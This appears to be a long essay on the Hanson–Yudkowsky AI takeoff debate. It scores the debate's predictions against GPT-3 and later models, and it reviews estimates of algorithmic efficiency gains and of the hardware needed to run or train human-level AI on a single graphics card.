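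The Dota 2 program did get help from its programmers, who wrote rules for buying items, limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters, and rewarded the program for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. Human examples can therefore be very valuable where exploration is difficult, as in StarCraft, but not every complex game requires them, since the Dota 2 program learned without them. Dota 2 is stronger evidence about compute, because Berner and colleagues described their work as an existing method scaled up to thousands of graphics chips.

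### Language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion words and word fragments from web pages, books and Wikipedia. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 1,700 years to read that much.

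GPT-3's design was simple by comparison. It is a transformer, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017, and consists mostly of the same kind of layer repeated 96 times. It differed from GPT-2, released a year earlier, mainly in having over a hundred times as many parameters and much more training. Nobody built separate parts for translation, arithmetic or answering questions. If a user wrote a few examples of a task, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without further training.

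Kokotajlo thought that Yudkowsky's points about AlphaGo Zero applied to GPT-3 too. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he noted that a standard transformer with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised programs, and that it improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. He was less sure that one project had got far ahead of the others, and later estimated that GPT-3 had led its rivals by a year or two.

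Language models are better evidence than Go for the question Hanson asked in 2017, because they are broad. One reader who found Hanson more convincing said then that they would move toward Yudkowsky's view if a long run of AI systems gained ability without becoming more complex. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a good example. But language models relied mainly on human data, which Yudkowsky had celebrated AlphaGo Zero for discarding. 1a3orn pointed out that Google's report on its 2023 model PaLM 2 credits more people for work on the data (18) than for work on the architecture.

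### The 2023 scoring

1a3orn took predictions from the collected debate and asked whether the next 15 years would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more. 1a3orn judged that Hanson's record was probably a little better overall, but thought other readers could reasonably call it anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The table states each claim in the form Yudkowsky would have accepted.

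| Claim | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky right |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky ahead, slightly |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson right |
| Improving one AI won't help others much | Hanson right |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson right |
| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear |
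| A few big insights will be enough | Depends on the reading |

Hanson's clearest failure was his prediction about Cyc, Lenat's database of facts. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents, and thought AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky doubted that Cyc understood the facts it stored, and suggested replacing its English names with random symbols to see what it could still do. Language models later learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc.

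This error affects how much credit Hanson should get for emphasising content. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, one reader argued that Hanson's view practically ruled out deep learning, since he expected different skills to need much separate engineering. He was right that a capable system would contain a huge amount of knowledge, but wrong about how the system would acquire it.

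Hanson had thought brain emulation was slightly more likely to come before hand-coded AI than after it. By 2023, AI had advanced a lot, while emulation seemed as distant as it had in 2008. 1a3orn gave this little weight because both Hanson and Yudkowsky had been very unsure of the dates.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would have trouble sharing knowledge because each would form its own concepts and its thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in most technologies, which would make sharing easier. 1a3orn judged Hanson right on this question because most of the field had adopted neural networks, and transformers in particular. Developers could also connect a vision network to a language model, or average the parameters of two image generators and get a working mixture.

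Several commenters thought this point should go to Yudkowsky. They noted that laboratories mostly train each new language model from scratch and discard the old one, which seems odd if knowledge is easy to transfer. Averaging language models works only if they began as the same model and shared the early part of their training. Others replied that developers can train one model on another's answers, as hobbyists were already doing with GPT-4. This does transfer content between projects, and it is much cheaper than repeating the original training. But the receiving model has to learn the material by training, just as it learns from people's writing, and nobody can directly insert a chosen piece of another model's knowledge.

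The verdict on improvements has a similar weakness. Discoveries in one project often help others, as when a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. However, a commenter argued that Yudkowsky had meant changes an AI makes to its own way of thinking. For a neural network, these would be changes to its parameters, and a change that helps one network is usually useless to another. This is a fair reading of what he wrote in 2008. But if an AI improves its successors by writing better training code, as human researchers do, other laboratories could use that code too unless its owner kept it secret.

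### Algorithms against compute

1a3orn was most confident that Yudkowsky had underrated compute. In the debate, Yudkowsky had ranked better thinking above bigger or faster minds, and had ranked a greater number of minds last. He had also suggested that a 1996 desktop might be enough for AGI. From 2012, the field progressed largely by using more compute. Even Keen Technologies, a start-up that used relatively little, needed a machine that 1a3orn judged more powerful than any supercomputer of 2008. Algorithms also became more efficient, but one commenter put that gain at 44-fold from 2012 to 2020, compared with more than 10,000-fold for the compute used in a training run.

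Another commenter suggested that researchers in 2008 might have taken many years to reach GPT-3 if they had been sent modern chips without the ideas. If they had instead been sent the recipe for a small language model such as GPT-J, they could have built a supercomputer and had the model working within a year. The commenter concluded that the main obstacle had been researchers' time to think and experiment.

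Rough figures partly support the 2008 predictions. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, Roadrunner, could sustain about 10^15 FLOP/s, so in principle it could have trained GPT-J in about six months. A 2008 desktop would have needed almost 50,000 years. So missing ideas were an obstacle, but a small team with these particular ones would still have needed one of the world's largest computers.

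Commenters also noted that a laptop could run a language model once someone else had trained it. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough for this were much worse than GPT-4 and couldn't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had described a human-level mind. That was a good answer for 2023, though better small models would weaken the comparison with GPT-4.

Yudkowsky attributed the heavy use of compute to "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not to a basic fact about computer science. He could be right, because the success of a method that uses a lot of compute doesn't prove that no method could succeed with less. He had also written in 2008 that brute force can substitute for understanding, so he should have been less surprised than 1a3orn's scoring suggests. But if researchers' limitations are stable, as he also said they often are, a forecast of what people will build has to account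 for them. In his 2008 estimate for a desktop, he gave little sign that they would matter so much.

### Did Yudkowsky predict simple, general systems?

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. By his account, Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training in many fields, while Yudkowsky had argued that complex architectures would generalise across them. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had argued for, and generalised more. He also said deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had expected in the debate. On this revised view, ordinary scaling might bring AI to human level before AI did much to improve itself.

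Yudkowsky remembered pointing out to Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design. 1a3orn couldn't find this argument in the collected debate, but did find a related one. Yudkowsky had written that an AI could hardly match people at biology research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. The related argument implies that capable AI will be broad, but not that its design will be simple. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had described general intelligence as a complex system of specialised, interdependent processes.

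Yudkowsky's claim that about ten insights were missing comes closer, but 1a3orn pointed out that a rocket depends on a few principles and is still a complicated machine. The claim can also be read in two ways, so 1a3orn didn't give either man the point. If it is about how research progresses, Hanson did better, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things. Yudkowsky did better if the claim is about how simple the finished design is. One commenter thought that Altman's little things were mostly engineering and that between zero and two real insights separated the two models, but outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's design.

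Scaling is harder for Yudkowsky to claim as a success. In 2008 he listed smooth progress past human level without much self-modification among the things that should not happen. If ordinary scaling produces such progress, it will have refuted an important part of his original argument, even if the result is as dangerous as he feared. The claim that reality was "more extreme" than he was makes sense only for generality and the pace of progress. Hanson's view was closer to what happened on how much compute AI would need.

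### Why language models divide the dispute

Yudkowsky and Hanson had each combined ideas that turned out to be separable. Yudkowsky expected a powerful general design to work on small computers and to need little from human culture. Hanson expected a system that relied on human knowledge to be a complicated assembly of parts, built up slowly by many people. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a general design, as Yudkowsky expected, but it relied on human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and OpenAI needed a data centre to build it.

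A programmer can write the basic design of GPT-3 in a few hundred lines of code, but its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 20,000 times the memory of a typical home computer of 1995. Before training, the parameters are random numbers and the model produces nonsense. Almost everything that distinguishes a useful model from a useless one is therefore content in Hanson's sense. The architecture is also indispensable, because a random-word generator given the same training text would learn nothing from it.

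Hanson had argued that even people with better brains would lose to the rest of humanity if they had to start alone in a forest, because society has accumulated so much knowledge. But a company training a language model can copy thousands of years of writing and train on it in months, much as Bostrom's idea of a content overhang suggests. The need for human knowledge therefore slowed AI less than Hanson expected. It also did little to give any one company a lasting lead, because rivals could collect much of the same text.

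One commenter on 1a3orn's post split the credit similarly, judging Yudkowsky clearly more accurate about short timelines and very general architectures. The commenter thought Hanson was more accurate about the importance of compute, massive investment, and large projects selling their products to the world. Such sales also fit Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would be useful before powerful ones arrived.

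The commenters disagreed about whether a model trained on human writing could go far beyond people. One argued that even a perfect imitator of chimpanzees would be no more capable than a chimpanzee, and that AlphaGo Zero had escaped this limit by making its own training data. Another replied that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it, including the events that people write about, so a very good predictor would have to know more than any one writer. Developers have since combined the two approaches by training language models on human writing and then by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming. Like AlphaStar, these models can discover things that weren't in their human examples, but they start from what people already know.

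## How far better algorithms have cut the hardware needed, 2012 to 2026

Yudkowsky's guess about a 1996 desktop assumed methods that nobody had found. Researchers have since tried to measure how quickly better methods reduce the amount of hardware needed.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and tracking the least training compute anyone has needed to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10^22 FLOP one year to 5 × 10^21 the next, the methods have become twice as efficient. A developer who adopts them gains about as much as from buying twice as many chips.

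Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with a 44th of the compute AlexNet had used in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months. Chips that double in power every two years improve only 11-fold in seven years. A later study of about a hundred image models, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, found a faster rate, with better algorithms worth a doubling of compute every nine months. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

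The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the data were so noisy that the halving time could be anywhere from two to 22 months. The total gain in efficiency over the period was roughly 22,000-fold. Even so, growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than growth in efficiency.

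### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to compare models that had never taken the same test. Their method places the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties on a single scale, so that a model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. Their main approach implied that the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, and an alternative approach implied a twentyfold fall.

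The highest estimates are of how fast the hardware needed to match an ability falls once some developer has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated a 16-fold or 60-fold fall per year, depending on how the trends were averaged. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

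These ranges are wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers must estimate trends from a handful of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls 240-million-fold in a year.

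In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence. Ho's best guess was that efficiency rose tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. But Ho found this hard to reconcile with the models themselves. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look very different.

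### Which innovations mattered

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The components included the rule each unit applies to its input, how the network represents word order, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

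The individual gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, should have multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the team measured only 7.9-fold. It hadn't tested better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Published estimates for these three could raise the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

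The team's explanation was that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An LSTM, the older type of network, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier pieces directly. When the researchers trained both types at several sizes, the transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

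A little algebra shows why the advantage keeps growing. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove is a × C^(−α) for an LSTM trained with compute C, and b × C^(−β) for a transformer, with β larger than α. If both reach the same error, the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's is proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the LSTM's compute. If α were three quarters of β, a figure chosen only for illustration, a training run 10,000 times as large would make the transformer's advantage ten times as great.

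The other innovation of this kind corrected how developers divided a larger budget between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of an increase into the network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at the same rate. The earlier advice did little harm in small runs but became more wasteful as runs grew.

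Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, they thought the whole gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold, less than chips improved in a decade.

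### What this means for small machines

The two small computers in this debate fall at opposite ends of that range. A mid-1990s desktop running at full speed for a year could do about 3 × 10^15 FLOP. In runs of about that size, all the innovations the team tested gave a combined gain of roughly eightfold. An RTX 5090 at its peak could do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, a quarter of the 2023 budget, so most of the large-scale savings should be available to it. Scale-dependence is therefore a serious problem for training AGI on a 1990s computer, but much less of one for training it on a modern gaming card.

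It also means that the gains from a single old idea can look like years of steady invention. If developers had switched to transformers in 2017, had no further ideas and only bought more chips, their advantage over LSTMs would still have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, with compute growing at its usual rate, a sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year on LSTMs. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same sequence shows no progress, because its advantage stays at twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough compute to use it.

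These results depend on a long extrapolation. The team's largest model had 29 million parameters, and its largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, some ten thousand times less than the compute budgets the team drew conclusions about. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers but have hardly studied how to train large LSTMs. The result is plausible, and Ho gives it a good deal of weight, but somebody with a bigger budget should repeat the experiment.

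Some evidence also suggests that small models have improved faster than these experiments imply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effect of compute from that of better methods, both shared and private to a company. Among the top models, compute explained 77% of performance at first and 88% later. But the smallest model that could reach a given score needed less and less compute, and better methods accounted for much more of its performance. These small models also had better training data, unlike the models in Gundlach's experiments.

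### Large ideas, small ideas and data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a far larger collection of web pages, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful material.

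Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the 2025 recipe and data were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year over six years, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two figures would give. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining the separate improvements overstates the total.

Patel and Han warned that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn both good and bad text. They also thought efficiency was the wrong measure of much of the work on model design, because many of the changes made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

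Gundlach was not convinced that data explains most of the gain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Much of the later gain may have come from training once on more text, and Gundlach guessed that better text alone produced a two- to fourfold gain.

The same post examines a contest, begun in 2024, to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight data-centre chips. Everyone uses the same text, so better data can't help. By 2026 the contestants had made training about 30 times as efficient, mostly through many modest changes. They started close to GPT-2, so Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years since 2019, which gives 1.6-fold a year. But the contestants took only about two years, which suggests that many small improvements were available to anyone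 who looked for them. Some of their tricks probably work only at this size, and the gains were slightly larger for smaller models, the opposite of what happened with the transformer.

Byrnes (2026) brought much of this evidence together in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He judged that the transformer was very important, but that other changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, had probably improved efficiency less than tenfold. The rest of the apparent progress came from better data, ways of handling longer texts, and engineering that fits programs to particular chips. Gains from that engineering are limited, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip.

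Byrnes doubted a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better methods gave about a fourfold gain each year, and suspected that it counted some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that slower communication between them reduces this to 40%. Its engineers do valuable work if they get back to 60%, but an estimate that already counted the new chips at 60% would count the same gain twice if it added this improvement.

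As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggested how this 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source of saving | Byrnes's rough guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Better learning methods | 5-fold |
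| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5-fold |

Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account could explain the total, so they don't confirm it. Commenters objected that recent Chinese models used more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach's team had not tested, one of which might double efficiency by itself. Byrnes first estimated the gain from better learning methods since 2018 at three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after the discussion. Others thought he should have counted the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. These stages have made models far more capable, and a small model trained this way can do things that a much larger one without such training can't.

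This record is fairly encouraging for the claim that few insights are missing. Measured on a logarithmic scale, one design change accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach's team found, and no later design change accounts for nearly as much. Byrnes concluded that once people have a good general method, they soon get close to the best it can do with the data and chips available. Christiano had similarly suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the tools, data and chips of 2017, might come close to the state of the art in three years.

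The same record counts against the claim that AGI needs little hardware, because the most important idea needed large computers to produce its gains. A small team could still have found many of the others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimates that researchers could have developed half of them on eight data-centre chips. But an idea that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be excellent at scale, and a team with little hardware would have no way to tell.

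### Chess on a 486 and language models on a gaming card

Chess offers a direct test of what an old computer could have done with better software. By running thousands of games between Stockfish 8, slowed-down copies of it and several older programs, hippke found that a 486 could have matched Deep Blue, which had needed 480 special chess chips. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, just under the 486's 70 million. Modern software reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

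The saving was smaller on the even slower computers of the 386 era, and hippke suspected that it would never exceed a factor of a thousand, because even the best program can't do much on a very slow machine. On an old processor, a chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to play at the same level, and some networks would not have run at all. This matters because recent AI consists mostly of neural networks.

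In a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to equal the 2021 version. The computing power needed therefore halved every 19 months, close to the rate for image recognition. Chess is an easy case for old hardware, though, because its rules fit on a page, while a general mind needs a great deal of knowledge about the world.

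Language models are a harder test, and they have moved to small machines quickly. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists as having 56 times as many parameters as EXAONE, scored 31% in 2023.

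The practical lag is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Teams that can afford more than one card are closer to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best openly available models of any size have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

These results are about inference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can run on a gaming card and does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, but OpenAI used about as much compute to train it as it had used for GPT-3. A single RTX 5090 would take about a century to do that much computation.

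Many small models also learn by distillation, which means training on a large model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could learn from it.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may explain much of the fall in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from Gundlach's group, found that the price of reaching a given score was falling five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold came from better algorithms. Byrnes attributed most of that threefold to distillation from ever better large models. One commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that as the large models improve, they can be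 distilled into smaller models that perform equally well. For example, a newer model distilled into 40 billion parameters might match an older one distilled into 100 billion. If Byrnes is right, models that run on small machines will keep improving only as long as somebody keeps building better models on large ones.

### From a brain to a 1996 desktop

Moravec's later estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations a second, is about 10^6 times the speed of a mid-1990s desktop, and Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is about 10^7 times. Suppose somebody builds an AGI that needs as much computing power as a brain, and better software then halves the requirement every eight months. The requirement would fall to the desktop's speed after about 20 halvings (log₂(10^6)) using Moravec's estimate, or about 23 using Carlsmith's, which would take 13 to 16 years. Other measured rates of software improvement give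 very different answers.

| Fall in compute per year | Based on | Years to close a gap of 10^6 to 10^7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 29 to 34 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 19 to 22 |
| 2.8-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 13 to 16 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 6 to 7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 3 to 4 |

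The wait for better algorithms to cut an AGI's hardware needs starts only when the AGI exists. If the first AGI needs ten times as much computing power as a brain, that adds more than two years to the wait, at a rate of one halving every eight months. AI systems that do research might shorten the wait by finding improvements faster than people do.

The calculation also applies a rate of progress in training to a gap in running speed. Training and running can improve at different rates, since developers often use extra compute in training to get a smaller model that needs less compute to run. The threefold annual fall in the cost of inference is a better match and gives almost the same answer. But it describes a few years of commercial language models, many of which could learn from larger models through distillation. A desktop AGI made that way would arrive after larger AGIs had already changed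 the world, so it could not be the surprise in the basement story.

The eight-month figure also comes from a period when training budgets were growing about fourfold a year. If much of the gain came from using transformers at ever larger sizes, that progress would not continue on a computer of fixed size, let alone one that is shrinking relative to the task. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress at all.

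Past gains also started from methods that people had invented recently and understood poorly, so there was a lot of waste to remove. The example starts from a machine as efficient as the brain, which natural selection has been refining for hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky may be right that the brain is very inefficient, but halvings measured on language models aren't evidence of how inefficient it is.

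The halvings have to stop at some point, and memory may set the limit before speed does. The smallest model on Epoch AI's list of models that run on a gaming card is a long way from AGI, yet it has about 4 billion parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, less than today's models normally use, it would take up about 500 megabytes, more than 30 times the memory of a typical home computer in 1995.

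## The revived case for human-level AI on a single graphics card, 2022 to 2026

A top gaming card of 2022 has over a thousand times as much memory as a home computer of 1995 and is about a million times as fast. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a computer with one RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's best gaming card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that the best gaming computer on sale in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or faster.

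He set a high bar for "human-level": the program must be able to invent new science as well as von Neumann could. But he allowed programmers about three years to make the program efficient after the method became widely known, and his odds cover only inference. The first AGI could therefore need a much larger machine without proving him wrong.

### Fitting a brain onto an RTX 4090

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of the signals that pass between brain cells, 10^13 to 10^15 a second, and lowered the top of the range to 10^14. He thought 10^14 was a better figure than 10^15 for the number of synapses, and that neurons fire closer to 0.1 times a second than once. He then allowed one FLOP per signal, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100. One reason was an account of cortical neurons in which their branches do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. The total is

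(10^13 to 10^14 signals per second) × (1 FLOP per signal) = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes considered even 10^14 very generous, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes vastly longer. Byrnes guessed that avoiding this kind of waste would save a factor of 100, though he said he was giving the figure without justification. He later added an example from video games. A perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, struggled to run at full speed on a 3,000 MHz computer, but good imitations had run on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. The programmers who wrote those knew which details of the console they could ignore,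 which nobody yet knows about the brain.

Memory looks like a bigger obstacle. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 10^14 synapses would fill 100,000 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24. Byrnes argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contained about 100 times as much information as a person has on subjects like vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip. A person's share would then be about 10^10 bits. He assumed that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which gives 10^11 bits for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about 8 × 10^10 bits.

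The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read an entire 10-gigabyte mind 100 times a second. Byrnes thought this speed was very likely enough, especially as most memories seem to stay inactive until something prompts them. For example, people often don't notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. He kept his odds the same because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes is four times what the card holds, so a mind that large would need several cards or have to use the computer's much slower main memory. The claim about a single card holds only if the true figure is well below his limit.

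Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics software and studied neuroscience, thought it was misleading to compare the brain with graphics cards by FLOP. Graphics cards are fastest when multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he estimated that a brain-sized network would need to fetch about one byte from memory for every FLOP. That is 10^14 bytes a second, which would require about 100 RTX 4090 cards.

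Byrnes answered that a more compact model could avoid the problem, and used GPT-3 to argue that compactness doesn't require extra computing. He estimated that the brain's language areas do about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the third of a second it takes to think a thought, and that GPT-3 needs about a tenth of that to process a piece of text and learn from it. Cannell put GPT-3's figure somewhat higher and replied that the language areas learn from perhaps a hundred times less text, which their extra size may make possible. This is a serious difficulty for Byrnes, because the AGI he has in mind must keep learning from limited experience, and GPT-3 is a poor guide to how much memory that takes.

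| Estimate for running human-level AGI | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|
| Byrnes, 10^14 FLOP/s at most | about 1 |
| Cannell, limited by memory speed | about 100 |
| Metaculus median, 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | about 3,600 |

The last figure comes from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, who were estimating what the requirement would be five years after the first demonstration of AGI. Byrnes suspected that some of them were imagining today's methods on a larger scale. He also noted that their question had a much lower bar than his. He thought a scaled-up language model, which could need an enormous amount of computing power, might meet it by brute force.

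His biggest worry was that researchers would miss a principle that saves the brain much work, and would make up for it with larger computers. He also listed unknown problems, a possible basic mistake in his argument about memory, and the possibility that people would find a needlessly complicated method without noticing which part of it mattered. His 25% chance of being wrong seems low for an estimate that depends on so many guesses, though some of them are probably too cautious. The calculation makes inference on one gaming card plausible, but it doesn't support the same claim about a 1996 desktop.

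### How much training would take

Relative to a year of work, training a person takes much less computation than training a language model. Raising a child to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer's next year of work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million, a figure apparently extrapolated from language models. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference, but he expects AGI to be closer to the human case.

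In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that a new kind of AI would reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. An RTX 4090 would need more than seven years to do this at its ordinary speed, or about eight months at 10^15 FLOP/s, the most Cannell thought it could reach. Byrnes acknowledges that training on one gaming card might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks, which a small company could easily afford.

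Cannell's figure is far higher. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, after allowing for how poorly graphics chips suit brain-like networks. The table shows how long the training would take under each estimate on ten data-centre chips with a combined speed of 10^16 FLOP/s. The middle estimate comes from a commenter on Byrnes's post, who thought a human lifetime of thinking might amount to 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

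| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on ten data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Cannell, low | 10^24 | 3 years |
| Cannell, high | 10^26 | 300 years |

Cannell was mainly responding to Yudkowsky, who had argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. Cannell answered that the brain does perhaps 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts. Making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considered too little for reliable computing with any practical technology. He added that being far from a physical limit doesn't make something badly designed, since a car is also far from the speed of light.

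Cannell made a similar argument about software. Evolution has been testing neural circuits for half a billion years and has found similar solutions in distant branches of life. AI researchers have rediscovered many of them. A design that is suddenly thousands of times better would therefore have to be very unusual and very hard to find. He compared this with video games, where programmers quickly learn to get the most out of each generation of hardware, and even a brilliant programmer will never get a modern game engine to run on an Atari.

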